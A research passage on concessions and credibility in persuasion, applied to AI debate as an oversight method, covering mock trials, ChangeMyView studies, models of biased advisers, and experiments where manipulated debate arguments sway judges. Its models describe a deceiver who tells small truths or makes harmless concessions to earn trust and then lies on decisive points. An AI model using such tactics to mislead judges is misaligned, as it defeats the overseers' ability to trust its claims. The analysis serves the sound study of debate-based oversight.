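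The finding is also weaker than it sounds. The exposed admission may have kept some benefit even though its result did not differ significantly from that of the prosecutor's version. In the first collision experiment, the admission with an excuse also did not differ significantly from the prosecutor's version, and nobody had exposed the tactic there. The best evidence that the accusation mattered would be a clear difference between the exposed admission and the same admission left unexposed, but Stanchi's account gives only the comparison with the prosecutor's revelation, and no percentages. Exposure seems likely to reduce the tactic's benefit, but the size of the reduction is much less certain.

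Even if exposure removes the whole benefit, it may not deter anyone. Suppose the damaging fact is sure to come out. Let $g$ be what a speaker gains by disclosing it first if nobody exposes the tactic, $c$ the cost if the opponent does, and $q$ the probability that the opponent does. Both $g$ and $c$ are measured against waiting for the opponent to reveal the fact. The speaker's expected gain is then

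$$(1-q)\,g - q\,c$$

In the collision case, $c$ seems to have been about zero. With $c = 0$, disclosing first is worthwhile on average unless the opponent exposes it every time. If the opponent exposes it half the time, it stops being worthwhile only when $c$ is at least as large as $g$. A judge who only corrects for the tactic therefore gives a debater no reason to stop trying it.

Another difficulty is that an opponent can make the same accusation against an honest speaker. A defendant who volunteers the truth out of conscience also reveals the fact first, and the prosecutor can call this manipulation too. If the fuel debater in the captain example concedes that the crew had quarrelled with the captain, the mutiny debater can call it a ploy. The experiment never tested an unfair accusation, so it can't show whether jurors would have noticed the unfairness.

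Exposing a concession as a tactic may matter less than it appears to. If exposure only cancels the effect of disclosing first, the judge is left with the facts, and an honest debater with better facts should do well. Exposure would matter a lot if judges punished a concession once the opponent had called it tactical, because the honest debater would then lose by admitting something true.

### Attentive and experienced audiences

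Some jurors may not need the warning. Howard, Brewer and Williams (2006), in *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts*, varied how carefully mock jurors could follow a criminal trial in which the damaging fact was the defendant's criminal record. One group heard a quiet, fast recording in complicated language, rated its sound quality as they listened, and believed they were only helping to test the materials. The other group could hear the trial properly and believed their answers mattered.

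Disclosure reduced guilty verdicts only in the distracted group. Those jurors seem to have found the speaker more credible and used this as a shortcut to a verdict. Among attentive jurors, disclosure may even have increased guilty verdicts, perhaps because they suspected a trick and overcorrected. This complicates the comparison between explanations, since credibility seems to matter most when people are not thinking hard.

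Experience may also protect people from the tactic. Weimann-Saks (2013), in a Hebrew article on immunity to stealing thunder, gave a version of the collision case to 25 retired judges and 103 other retirees. The other retirees felt more warmly towards the defendant when he revealed the damaging fact himself (an average of 7.00) than when the prosecution revealed it (4.72). The judges' ratings did not differ significantly. Weimann-Saks concludes that people who often see the tactic become immune to it.

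That conclusion needs more evidence. Only 13 judges read one version and 12 the other, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and many judges had refused to fill in the questionnaire. The article reports the contrast between judges and other retirees as significant at the 1% level, but its statistic ($F = 3.75$, with 1 and 100 degrees of freedom) just misses even the 5% level. Verdicts also did not differ significantly overall according to who had revealed the fact.

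### Failures to find the effect

Nearly all the successful experiments come from Williams and his collaborators. Kotowski tried to reproduce the effect with 180 students, who read stories about a dispute over bicycle pedals that broke, a job interview and a new romance. In each story, someone had something damaging to reveal. The students then rated how persuasive that person or their lawyer had been, on a scale from 1 to 100.

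In the pedal dispute, the maker's lawyer scored 47.8 when nobody mentioned that the pedals were weaker than earlier ones, 46.4 when an independent investigation revealed it, and between 42.2 and 49.2 when the company admitted it. This is a poor test of disclosure because revealing the weakness barely lowered the score. The job interview is more informative. An applicant for a bank job scored 66.7 when nobody mentioned that he had been fired for stealing, 53.2 when a telephone call revealed it, and between 41.9 and 47.9 when he admitted it. Admitting it did not help and, if anything, was worse than being found out.

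Kotowski blames the weak result on the students' lack of motivation, since they had to work through 25 pages and 33 students at first handed in substantially incomplete answers. But Howard and colleagues later found that the tactic worked on distracted jurors and not on attentive ones, so boredom should arguably have made the effect easier to detect. Other weak results are harder to see because many of the studies were unpublished. Weimann-Saks describes three experiments on dating in which people revealed herpes, past alcoholism or HIV, and none found a statistically significant benefit from disclosing it oneself.

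### How a debater differs from a defendant

Defendants who steal thunder admit a damaging fact that the jury will probably hear anyway. The mutiny debater is in the same position when it admits that the fuel gauge was near empty. If the fuel debater is sure to quote the gauge reading, the mock trials suggest that the mutiny debater should mention it first. According to Weimann-Saks's review, an admission does not help once the other side has revealed the fact.

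The correction about the date of the storm is different because it does hardly any damage. The best-supported explanation of why stealing thunder works is that jurors reinterpret a damaging fact as less damaging, and this correction leaves them almost nothing to reinterpret. It could be worthwhile only if it made the speaker more credible, and the mock trials provide weaker support for a credibility effect. They also give little reason to expect a speaker who discloses something to do better than one with nothing to disclose, and a debater needs that advantage for a minor concession to help.

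Some lawyers recommend conceding points that don't threaten the main argument in order to look reasonable, a style of brief writing that Stanchi describes. The main evidence for it is a study by Stratman, who asked court clerks to think aloud while reading briefs in an appeal about a mining company's fine. The lawyers had conceded almost nothing. The clerks thought this unfair to the other side and dismissed about 70% of the supporting cases the briefs cited. But in the passage Stratman analysed most closely, the lawyers attacked the lower court's ruling in a nearly disrespectful tone, and no clerk read a version with concessions, so the clerks may have objected to the tone or to weak arguments.

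Like most of the persuasion experiments, mock trials have no known correct answer, but they show that jurors can weigh the same fact differently depending on who mentions it first. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether a lawyer's willingness to admit the fact is evidence about the lawyer's case.

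## Concessions in online arguments on ChangeMyView

Unlike speakers in a mock trial, who follow a script written by the researchers, people on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView choose what to concede. The person they are arguing with then says publicly whether the argument worked. The forum is a record of persuasion in real exchanges, but it bears on AI debate only by analogy because the arguers are people.

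### How the forum records a change of mind

A poster states a view and gives reasons for it in at least 500 characters. Posters must sincerely hold the view and be open to changing it. Anyone replying directly must challenge some part of the view or ask a clarifying question, so people may argue against posts they mostly agree with, much as a debater with an assigned side might. If a reply changes the poster's view in any way, the poster answers with the Greek letter delta and explains what changed.

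Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected the forum's discussions from January 2013 to August 2015 for *Winning Arguments*, and the later studies of concession use their corpus. They paired each line of argument that won a delta with a losing one under the same post, choosing the loser whose first reply shared the most vocabulary with the winner's. Both arguments in a pair addressed the same person and usually made similar points, so they should differ mostly in presentation.

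Winning replies tended to be longer. Picking the longer of two opening replies identified the winner 60% of the time, and counting everything the challenger wrote in the exchange raised that to 66%. Winning replies also contained more hedges, words such as "probably" that soften a claim. But when Tan and colleagues cut the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter, the difference in hedging was no longer significant. They warn that cutting also discards much of the text, and they don't claim that any of their findings are causal. Length could also explain a link between concessions and winning, since a longer reply has more room for concessions.

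### Concessions labelled by hand

Musi, Ghosh and Muresan (2018), in *ChangeMyView Through Concessions*, tested the old claim in rhetoric that conceding a point makes a speaker more persuasive. They define a concession as an exchange in which one person makes a point, and a second person accepts it as valid but then makes a claim that may conflict with it ("You're right that the sequel looks better, but the story makes no sense"). This definition covers tactical concessions of points the other side has already made, but not weaknesses that speakers volunteer before anyone mentions them, as the lawyers in the mock trials did.

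Finding such concessions takes judgment, because "but" has many other uses. Musi and colleagues collected sentences containing "but", "though", "however" or "while", which made up 85% of the possible concession markers in the corpus. An expert labelled about 1,000 of them. Crowd workers labelled two more samples of 1,220 sentences each, with five workers per sentence, but they often disagreed (agreement was 0.31 and 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The team then trained a classifier on the expert's labels and ran it on most of the remaining corpus.

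| What was counted | In winning arguments | In losing arguments | Share in winning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions, expert's labels | 99 | 130 | 43% |
| Concessions, first crowd sample | 78 | 101 | 44% |
| Concessions, second crowd sample | 85 | 83 | 51% |
| Concessions, classifier's predictions | 1,112 | 795 | 58% |
| All uses of "but", "however" and "while" | 5,110 | 6,884 | 43% |

Musi and colleagues conclude that concessions were about equally common in winning and losing arguments. The difference was statistically significant only in the first crowd sample, where concessions were less common in winning arguments. The last row of the table supports their conclusion. Winning arguments contained 43% of the uses of three of the four markers and 45% of the concessions that people labelled, so a marker such as "but" was about as likely to introduce a concession in a winning argument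 as in a losing one.

The classifier's predictions look quite different, with 40% more concessions in winning arguments. This is weak evidence, because only 38% of the concessions the classifier flagged in the second crowd sample were real. Its mistakes may also inflate the count for winning arguments, because it treats words like "you" and "your" as possible signs of a concession, and Tan and colleagues found more of those words in winning replies.

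The proposed explanation for the null result is that concessions have become routine on the forum. Its rules push everyone to be charitable, so a poster may read "I see your point, but" as a formula and infer nothing about the person using it. If so, a concession should impress people more where it is less expected. As a partial check, the team ran the classifier on Yahoo News comments that contained the same four markers. It found concessions in 49% of the comments that annotators had labelled persuasive and in 33% of the others. But the annotators judged whether a comment used persuasive language or was meant to persuade, and nobody recorded whether it changed a reader's mind. Bystanders may associate conceding with persuasive writing even when it has no effect on the person addressed.

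If routine explains the result, concession could lose its value in AI debate once judges have seen many debaters do it. This would apply to human judges who remember earlier debates and to a judge model trained on them, but not to a judge that starts fresh each time.

### A larger analysis with the opposite result

*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) found that concession was the best predictor of a delta among ten rhetorical strategies. The study used 3,051 posts from the same corpus, with 293,297 comments. A language model described the strategies in each reply in a word or two, producing more than 1,700 phrases. The researchers and the model grouped these into ten categories, and the model then marked which categories each reply contained.

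To allow for the rest of the conversation, they cut each discussion off at a random point and had another language model rate, from 1 to 10, how likely the poster was to change their mind. They converted the rating to a number $p$ between 0 and 1. Their best model of the log-odds of a delta has this general form:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{delta})}{1-P(\text{delta})} = \alpha + \gamma p + \sum_{j=1}^{10} \beta_j s_j + \sum_{j=1}^{10} \theta_j\, p\, s_j$$

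Here $s_j$ is 1 if the reply uses strategy $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The last sum lets the value of a strategy depend on how promising the conversation already looked.

The coefficient for conceding and compromising was 0.86, and for building empathy and rapport it was 0.39. Logical reasoning and evidence (−0.16), challenging the poster's assumptions and arguments (−0.37), and deflecting attention (−0.48) had significantly negative coefficients. The other five strategies, including appeals to the writer's own authority, had no significant effect. Taken alone, a coefficient of 0.86 multiplies the odds of a delta by about 2.4, but the effect of a concession in this model changes with the forecast, so 2.4 is not an average effect. The forecast is also a poor proxy for the rest of the conversation, since its errors were slightly larger than those of the reference forecast even after the researchers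 rescaled it.

The paper claims that replies that *begin* with concessions do better, but its labels record only whether a concession appears anywhere in the reply. The claim about openings rests on examples. In one, a poster argued that a well-paid but unpleasant job is better than an enjoyable one that pays less. An unsuccessful reply opened by calling the poster's reasoning flawed. The successful one first agreed that moving from $25,000 a year to $70,000 would probably make a person happier, even in a duller job, and then argued that more money matters less beyond a comfortable income.

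Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, in *Change My View*, a conference version of the same work, explain the result with a small model of belief. Two people, $A$ and $B$, disagree about a conclusion $P$ because they disagree about a background assumption $M$, such as whether a source is reliable. After both see the evidence $E$, the gap between their beliefs in $P$ is

$$\bigl[\Pr(P \mid M) - \Pr(P \mid \neg M)\bigr]\cdot\bigl|\Pr\nolimits_A(M \mid E) - \Pr\nolimits_B(M \mid E)\bigr|$$

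where $\neg M$ means that $M$ is false. On this account a concession brings the two closer together on $M$, and so closer on $P$.

The weakness of this explanation is that a challenger who grants the poster's assumption closes the gap by moving toward the poster, which in the model gives the poster no reason to change their mind. The model explains persuasion only if the concession also changes something the poster believes, such as whether the challenger is arguing in good faith. That would be a gain in credibility, the same mechanism that advertising researchers and lawyers have proposed.

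### Why the two results differ

The two studies counted different things. Musi and colleagues checked whether each use of four words introduced a concession to something the other person had said. Freeborn and colleagues classified whole replies, and their concession category includes offering a compromise and finding common ground, with or without a "but". Their label may therefore be closer to a conciliatory manner than to the admission of a particular point. A hand check of 200 replies suggested that the label was reasonably accurate, but Freeborn and colleagues had not yet completed a formal comparison between annotators.

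Length is another possible reason. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared 3,016 pairs of winning and losing replies from the same corpus and found that length was the strongest predictor of a delta, with an odds ratio of 1.46. Including a link had an odds ratio of 1.16, and using definitive words such as "certainly" had one of 1.07, so readers did not reward only cautious writing. Freeborn and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length, but argue that it would not explain why concession works differently in different conversations. It could still inflate the coefficient for concession in all of them. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, since longer replies also have more room for evidence and criticism, and both had negative coefficients.

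They also haven't controlled for topic or for a reply's position in the discussion. Tan and colleagues found that, among posts with at least ten challengers, the first two were about three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since a challenger may become more gracious once the poster has started to give way. Neither study compared the same person's replies with and without concessions, so some of the apparent benefit may come from the experience of arguers who happen to concede often.

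Concessions might also work mainly at the start of a reply, but neither study measured this. The only direct evidence comes from *Analyzing the Semantic Types of Claims and Premises* (Hidey, Musi and colleagues, 2017), which labelled 78 discussions between a poster and a single challenger. The challenger had won a delta in half of them, and challengers opened with agreement more often in those discussions than in the rest. The difference was significant at the 5% level, but it was one of many comparisons and involved very few cases, since only about 14 of the 278 posts (5%) opened with an agreement. The original posters probably wrote some of those.

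The hand-labelled study is better evidence on tactical concession as defined here, because people checked that each case was a tactical concession. It provides no evidence that conceding helps on average. The larger analysis makes it plausible that a conciliatory reply helps, but the size of the benefit will remain very uncertain until someone repeats the analysis with controls for length and author.

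### When the judge is the person being argued with

On ChangeMyView, the person who awards the delta is also the person whose argument the challenger is criticising. A challenger who says "you're right about that" compliments the judge and makes it less embarrassing for them to change their mind. Direct criticism does the opposite, which may be why it had a negative coefficient. In AI debate, a debater who concedes compliments its opponent, and the judge has much less of a personal stake.

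The forum also rewards challengers who change only part of a poster's view. In the salary example, the challenger granted much of the poster's view and won by adding a limit to it. A debater with an assigned answer can't narrow its claim this way. If the mutiny debater conceded that a fuel shortage explained most of the captain's decision and argued only that the crew's mood also mattered, it would have abandoned its answer.

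Public debates are closer to AI debate in both respects. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) studied 108 debates from the American series Intelligence Squared, in which two teams argue for and against a motion. The audience votes before and after, and the team whose share of the vote grows more wins. The study looked for words that one team introduced during the open discussion and the other team then used at least twice. Winning teams took up more of their opponents' points in this way than losing teams did.

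Debate teams mostly took up their opponents' points to attack them. Three annotators examined a random sample of 50 such points and judged that the opposing team had challenged 26 and supported 7, that 4 were unclear, and that 13 weren't really shared points. The sample wasn't divided into winners and losers, so it can't show which side conceded more. It does suggest that granting an opponent's points is uncommon and distinct from engaging with them, which helps. Length didn't help predict who won these debates, perhaps because the format limits speaking time, but measures of how teams used each other's points predicted the winner 63% to 65% of the time. For an AI debater, this favours answering the opponent's points over admitting them.

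### No record of who was right

Like the persuasion experiments and the mock trials, deltas and audience votes can't show whether conceding helps people who are right more than people who are wrong. Most posts on ChangeMyView don't have a checkable answer. When Chen and colleagues used a language model to sort the posts in their sample, 28% made factual claims, 45% made value judgments, and 27% were about what people should do.

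None of these studies compared how much conceding helped challengers who attacked true claims with how much it helped those who attacked false ones. The factual posts would allow that comparison if someone established which of their claims were true.

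## How much a concession should count: models of a judge and a biased expert

A judge can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate how much weight to give a speaker's willingness to concede. Three economic models help explain why that weight tends to shrink once speakers know that judges give it. The economists had people such as financial advisers and lobbyists in mind, so their models apply to AI debate only by analogy.

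### What a cheap concession is worth

Suppose the mutiny debater corrects the date of the storm and then claims, with no quotation to prove it, that the crew answered to the first mate. Suppose also that half of all debaters are *candid* and half are *advocates*. Candid debaters are careful about what they assert, and 90% of their uncheckable claims are true. Advocates assert whatever helps them, and 50% of their uncheckable claims are true. A candid debater can still be on the wrong side, so this distinction is different from the one between honest and dishonest debaters. With these numbers, an uncheckable claim from an unknown debater is true 70% of the time.

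Let $\pi$ be the share of debaters who are candid, $a$ the probability that a candid debater makes a concession, and $b$ the probability that an advocate does. After hearing a concession, the judge should believe that the debater is candid with probability

$$P(\text{candid} \mid \text{concession}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)\,b}$$

If candid debaters concede 80% of the time and advocates 20%, the probability that a debater who concedes is candid is 80%. The claim about the crew is then true with probability $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5$, or 82%, so correcting the date of the storm has raised the judge's belief in a claim on a different subject by 12 percentage points.

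The whole gain comes from the likelihood ratio $a/b$, which is four here because candid debaters concede four times as often as advocates. If both conceded equally often, the ratio would be one and the judge would learn nothing from a concession.

The judge also has to trust debaters who concede nothing less than it did at the start. With these numbers, a debater who makes no concession is candid with probability 20%, and its claim is true with probability 58%. Half of all debaters concede, so the average of 82% for those who concede and 58% for those who don't is the 70% the judge started from. A judge who rewards concessions without penalising their absence will trust debaters too much overall.

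The storm correction barely weakens the mutiny debater's case, so advocates have good reason to copy it. The table shows what happens as more of them do, while candid debaters still concede 80% of the time.

| Advocates who concede | Chance that a conceding debater is candid | Chance that its claim is true | Chance that a claim is true if the debater concedes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 82% | 58% |
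| 50% | 62% | 75% | 61% |
| 80% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 95% | 46% | 68% | 82% |

When advocates concede as often as candid debaters, the right figure is again 70%. When they concede more often, a concession counts slightly against the speaker, and arguing without one is a better sign of candour.

A judge who hasn't noticed the change will still give a conceding debater's claim an 82% chance of being true, which is 12 points too high. Advocates get most of the benefit. The judge's average belief in their claims rises from 63% to 77%, though still only half of those claims are true. Once the judge adjusts, he or she gives every claim a 70% chance. Candid debaters are then worse off than before the change, when the judge's average belief in their claims was 77%.

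### Truth as an investment

The calculation takes the advocates' behaviour as given. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considered why a person with bad motives would behave reliably. In his model, one person must decide whether to trust another and can judge the other's motives only from their actions. Someone with bad motives can therefore gain by being accurate and useful for a while, then exploiting the trust this earns.

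Morris (1997) extended this model. In each round, the world is in one of two states. An adviser has information about the state and reports to a decision-maker, who can't observe the state and acts on the report. Everyone then learns the true state, and a new round begins with a new question. Some rounds matter more than others. A good adviser wants the decision-maker to choose well, while a bad one has other aims.

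In simplified form, the bad adviser lies in the current round if

$$x\,g > \delta\,(V_{\text{trusted}} - V_{\text{exposed}})$$

Here $x$ is the importance of the current decision and $g$ is the gain from a lie about a decision of importance one. $V_{\text{trusted}}$ and $V_{\text{exposed}}$ are what the adviser can expect from later rounds if its reputation is intact and if it has been exposed, respectively, and $\delta$ is how much it cares about the future. The left side is small when little is at stake, so the adviser tells the truth until a decision is important enough, and then it lies.

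This behaviour can be an equilibrium because it suits both sides. The decision-maker listens because the adviser may be good and even a bad adviser is usually truthful about small matters. The bad adviser is truthful about them so that the decision-maker will still listen when a large matter comes up.

By the same reasoning, truthfulness about small matters should earn little trust. If good advisers always tell the truth and bad ones tell it 90% of the time on trivial questions, one true answer to a trivial question raises the chance that the adviser is good from 50% to only about 53%. If bad advisers tell the truth on important questions perhaps 20% of the time, one true answer to an important question raises it from 50% to about 83%. The storm correction is a trivial truth. The claim about the crew decides the debate, so a bad adviser would use the trust it had gained to lie about that.

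A debate gives the judge less protection against lies than Sobel's game gives the decision-maker. In the game, the decision-maker eventually discovers a lie and stops listening. A debate judge may never learn whether a claim was true, and a debater who won't face the same judge again has no future influence to protect. Such a debate is like the last round of Sobel's game, when a bad adviser has no reason to tell the truth about anything that matters.

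A dishonest adviser can also avoid exposure when its information is unreliable. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to insiders whose information is sometimes wrong. Because honest insiders also sometimes make false announcements, an opportunist can mislead the public repeatedly and never be fully found out. A debater that readily corrects small mistakes may benefit similarly, because the judge comes to see its errors as honest ones.

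Sobel assumed that good advisers tell the truth, but Morris found that they may have a reason not to. His example is a social scientist who isn't racist but whose honest recommendation on one policy matches what racists want. Making that recommendation would leave the policymaker more suspicious of her, even if events later proved her right, and her future advice would count for less. If this decision matters little enough to her, she may recommend the opposite. Morris shows that if the current decision is important enough, there is an equilibrium in which the good adviser tells the truth, but if it is unimportant enough, the advice carries no information in any equilibrium.

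A debater speaks against its suspected bias by making concessions. If judges reward concessions, even a candid debater has a reason to concede points it doesn't believe. Debate usually relies on the opponent to expose false statements, but the opponent has no motive to expose one that helps its own side. For example, the fuel debater might agree that the crew were close to mutiny in order to look fair, and the mutiny debater would be unlikely to correct it.

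### Conceding enough to pass for honest

Sobel's adviser builds trust over time. *Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) explains why a biased expert would concede points in a single message. One example is an advertisement for the database program dBase IV that admitted the program cost more than its competitors and handled errors less well. Dziuda's game has one expert and no opponent, so it is closer to consultancy than to debate.

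In the ship version of the game, the story contains some number of relevant facts of equal weight, each favouring either the mutiny or the fuel shortage. The expert knows all of them and can quote any of them accurately, but can't invent any. The judge doesn't know how many there are, so the expert can't prove that it has left nothing out. An honest expert quotes every fact, while a *persuader* wants the judge to choose the mutiny whatever the facts are. The judge doesn't know which sort of expert is speaking, and chooses the mutiny if it estimates that a high enough share of the facts favour it. The expert doesn't know how high that share has to be.

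Persuaders can't all quote every fact for the mutiny and none against it in equilibrium, although intuition suggests they should. If they did, a message with one contrary fact could come only from an honest expert. The judge would believe it almost completely, since an honest expert with only one contrary fact has a very strong case. Persuaders would then want to include one contrary fact too.

The judge also can't keep rewarding each further admission. If the judge did, experts would admit as many contrary facts as they could, so an expert who admitted only one or two would have no more to admit. The judge would have to believe such an expert almost completely, which would leave little room for belief to rise with further admissions.

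In the remaining equilibrium, the judge's belief is the same however many contrary facts the expert admits, up to some limit, because two inferences cancel. Fewer admissions mean a stronger case if the expert is honest, but more hidden facts if it is a persuader. For these inferences to cancel exactly, a persuader with few contrary facts can admit them all, while one with many must admit fewer the more it has. A persuader with nine contrary facts therefore admits fewer than one with five.

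Dziuda's equation for the limit gives exact figures once we choose a distribution of facts. Suppose that a story has at most twenty relevant facts, that every mixture of facts for and against is equally likely, and that half of experts are honest. If the expert has quoted ten facts for the mutiny, a persuader admits at most 3.6 contrary facts (Dziuda treats the number of facts as continuous). The judge estimates that 74% of all the facts favour the mutiny, whether the expert has admitted none, one or three. Anyone who admits more than 3.6 must be honest, so the judge takes the message at face value. An expert who admits six contrary facts therefore proves its honesty but gets an estimate of 62.5% (ten of sixteen facts), which is less favourable than the 74% a persuader gets.

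If 90% of experts are honest, the biased expert in this example admits at most two contrary facts, and the judge's estimate is 83%. If almost none are honest, the limit rises to about 4.4 facts and the estimate falls to 69%. A biased expert therefore concedes more to a suspicious judge but persuades them less.

The game has many equilibria. Dziuda concludes in the published version, *Strategic argumentation* (2011), that in all of them the biased expert mixes arguments for and against its preferred alternative, the contrary arguments don't influence the decision-maker, and the expert wins only by giving enough favourable ones. In the persuasion experiments reviewed by O'Keefe and Hoeken, two-sided messages similarly had an average effect near zero, while giving more evidence had a dependable effect. The match is loose, since audiences for a single leaflet or broadcast have had little chance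 to learn how often biased speakers concede.

Although concessions can gain the expert little in this model, the judge can still choose wrongly. A judge facing a persuader may choose the mutiny even when most of the facts are against it. A sceptical judge may also reject an honest expert's strong case because the expert has few facts to quote. Dziuda shows that the judge does better when she knows more precisely how many facts to expect, because she can then estimate how many the expert has hidden. When the expert is probably a persuader, she may even do better with a less informed expert, who has less to hide.

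All facts in Dziuda's model have equal weight, so her persuader can't choose a harmless one to admit, such as the date of the storm. A real debater can search for the least damaging admission, which gives the judge more reason to ignore harmless concessions than in the model.

### Paying for candour with a damaging fact

When the mutiny debater admits that the fuel gauge was near empty, the judge learns a fact about the ship as well as something about the speaker. Suppose the judge thinks the two explanations equally likely beforehand. A near-empty gauge has a probability of 0.9 if the captain turned back for lack of fuel and 0.3 if he turned back because of a mutiny. Then

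$$P(\text{mutiny} \mid \text{gauge}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.25$$

The judge should make this reduction from 50% to 25% no matter who mentions the gauge. Credit for candour is a separate adjustment, and it has to be large to offset the reduction.

A rough comparison in odds shows how large. The storm correction raised the probability of the claim about the crew from 70% to 82%, which nearly doubled its odds (from 2.3 to 4.6). The gauge reading divides the odds on the mutiny by three. Even if the admission earns as much credit as the storm correction did, and the mutiny case rests entirely on the claim about the crew so that the credit carries over in full, the debater falls from 50% to about 39%.

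To break even, the admission would have to triple the odds on the claim, raising its probability to 87.5%. For that, the judge would need to be about 94% sure that the debater is candid. Starting from an even chance, this requires candid debaters to admit such facts fifteen times as often as advocates do. That is possible because advocates have a strong reason to keep quiet about the gauge. But if the admission helped the debater's case, advocates would start making it too, the ratio would fall below fifteen, and the admission would stop helping.

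This compares admitting the gauge reading with a debate in which nobody mentions it. If the fuel debater is certain to quote it, the judge's probability of mutiny will be 25% even without the admission, and the same credit for candour raises it to 39%. As in the mock trials, conceding a fact that the opponent will reveal anyway does little further harm to a debater's case, so advocates will concede it as readily as candid debaters. A judge who understands this should give hardly any credit for admitting something the opponent was about to prove.

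### Two interested parties before one judge

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision-maker can rely on people who all have a stake in the decision. These people have verifiable information, which they can withhold but can't falsify. The old argument for adversarial trials and a free press is that competition between such parties brings out everything relevant, and they examined when this is true.

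A judge can sometimes learn the truth from a single interested party. Suppose the judge knows that the mutiny debater has read the gauge and wants to win, and that the gauge can read full, half or empty. A debater who saw a full tank would say so, since it helps the mutiny case. The judge can therefore infer that a silent debater saw a half-full or empty tank. But a debater who saw half a tank would then say so to keep the judge from suspecting an empty one, so the judge can infer that a silent debater saw an empty tank. By assuming the worst about silence, the judge learns the reading in every case. This requires a judge who knows that the gauge exists, knows what the debater wants, and reasons through these steps. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary with such a judge.

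If the judge lacks the knowledge or doesn't reason this way, competition is not generally enough either. The exception that matters for debate is when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Competition can then reduce or even eliminate the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. The reason, which Gentzkow and Kamenica give, is that if some party wants the truth known, whatever it is, all of it will come out. Suppose the judge is about to choose the mutiny only because nobody has mentioned the gauge. The fuel debater can change the verdict by quoting the reading, so it will. An outcome therefore can't be stable if the judge is wrong only because nobody has quoted an available fact.

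In such a contest, Dziuda notes, it does not matter how many unfavourable facts each side discloses, because the parties' aims are known and their opponents will disclose the rest. The judge in a zero-sum debate can therefore count the fact about the gauge without considering that the mutiny debater supplied it, or why.

AI debates only partly meet the conditions this result depends on. Vaccari (2023) notes that it holds when the parties are well informed and misreporting is prohibitively costly, and examines what happens when they can misreport at a reasonable cost. Where a program checks quotations against the story, a false quotation is easily caught, so the gauge reading fits the model. The claim that the crew answered to the mate is easy to make up, and the fuel debater has no quotation that settles it. Competition therefore helps the judge most with facts that can be checked against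 the story, where she has less need to rely on the debaters' credibility.

*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) treats a debate as a way for an uninformed listener to get information from two informed debaters with contradictory positions. It limits how much the debaters can reveal, as a word limit does, so each must choose what to leave out. A concession then takes up space that could have held evidence. None of the captain calculations include this loss to the speaker.

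### Two copies of one model

In many AI debate experiments, both debaters are copies of the same model, and the experimenter decides which copy defends which answer. The reasoning about candid debaters and advocates then doesn't apply, because it assumes that debaters differ in character and that conceding helps to tell them apart. Two copies have the same character, so if correcting the date of the storm shows that the mutiny debater is careful about its claims, it shows the same about the fuel debater. The judge should therefore increase its trust in both debaters' uncheckable claims equally, not just in those of the copy that conceded. This gives neither side an advantage.

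The copies differ only in their situations. One has the correct answer and the other doesn't, so a concession can still be evidence about which situation the speaker is in. The relevant ratio is no longer between candid debaters and advocates:

$$\frac{P(\text{concession} \mid \text{the speaker's answer is correct})}{P(\text{concession} \mid \text{the speaker's answer is wrong})}$$

The ratio of how often a debater concedes when it is right to how often it concedes when it is wrong could be above or below one. A debater with the correct answer can give away details more safely, but one with the wrong answer has more need to look fair. Suppose a model corrects a minor error of its own in 30% of debates when its answer is right and in 60% when it is wrong. The ratio is one half, and a judge who gave the answer a 50% chance of being right should lower that to 33% on hearing the correction. If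 the percentages were reversed, the judge should raise it to 67%. To measure the ratio, someone would have to count concessions in debates with known answers, and the result would be valid only for that model, trained in that way.

A judge can learn more from whether a debater rebuts a damaging fact than from the admission itself. Suppose there is an even chance that the story mentions a fuel depot within reach, and that a capable mutiny debater would quote the passage 90% of the time if it existed. If the debater grants the gauge reading and then says nothing about fuel, the chance that the story mentions a depot falls from 50% to about 9%. This argument from silence, found in Milgrom and Roberts's work, applies well to AI debaters because they have read the whole story and are trying to win. It doesn't require the judge to assess their character. A bare admission should therefore lower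 the judge's confidence in the debater's case more than a rebutted one, although in the mock trials only the bare admission clearly reduced guilty findings.

A concession also means that the judge can usually stop checking a point, such as whether the gauge was near empty, once both copies agree on it. But agreement between copies is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts, because both copies may have misread the passage in the same way.

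## Human and AI judges faced with credibility cues and concessions

The calculations for the captain example assume a judge who weighs every fact and every sign of candour correctly. Real judges make mistakes, and two experiments from October 2026 measured some of these in debates between AI systems. Neither experiment varied whether a debater conceded anything, so they are only indirect evidence about concession. Two other studies, which tested how language models read arguments outside debate, are more relevant to concession and credibility but apply to debate by analogy.

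### Detective stories with one side's argument altered

Researchers at Brown University built the debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* from four short detective stories with known solutions, such as one about a necklace that disappears during a cocktail party. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each debater spoke three times, first recounting facts from the story, then making its accusation, and finally rebutting the other side. The judges read the debate but not the story.

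The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways and left the other side's speeches unchanged. For each story they made one unaltered debate and sixteen altered ones, 68 debates in all. Half of the alterations helped the debater who was right, and half helped the debater who was wrong. They recruited 400 people online and kept 369 after excluding those who read implausibly fast or couldn't say what the story was about. Each person judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

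| Manipulation | How the altered side argued | Shift toward that side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Added another reason with its own facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Kept returning to its first accusation as the point of comparison | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Restated ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Overlooked fallacies | Relied on a flawed form of reasoning, such as a straw man | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
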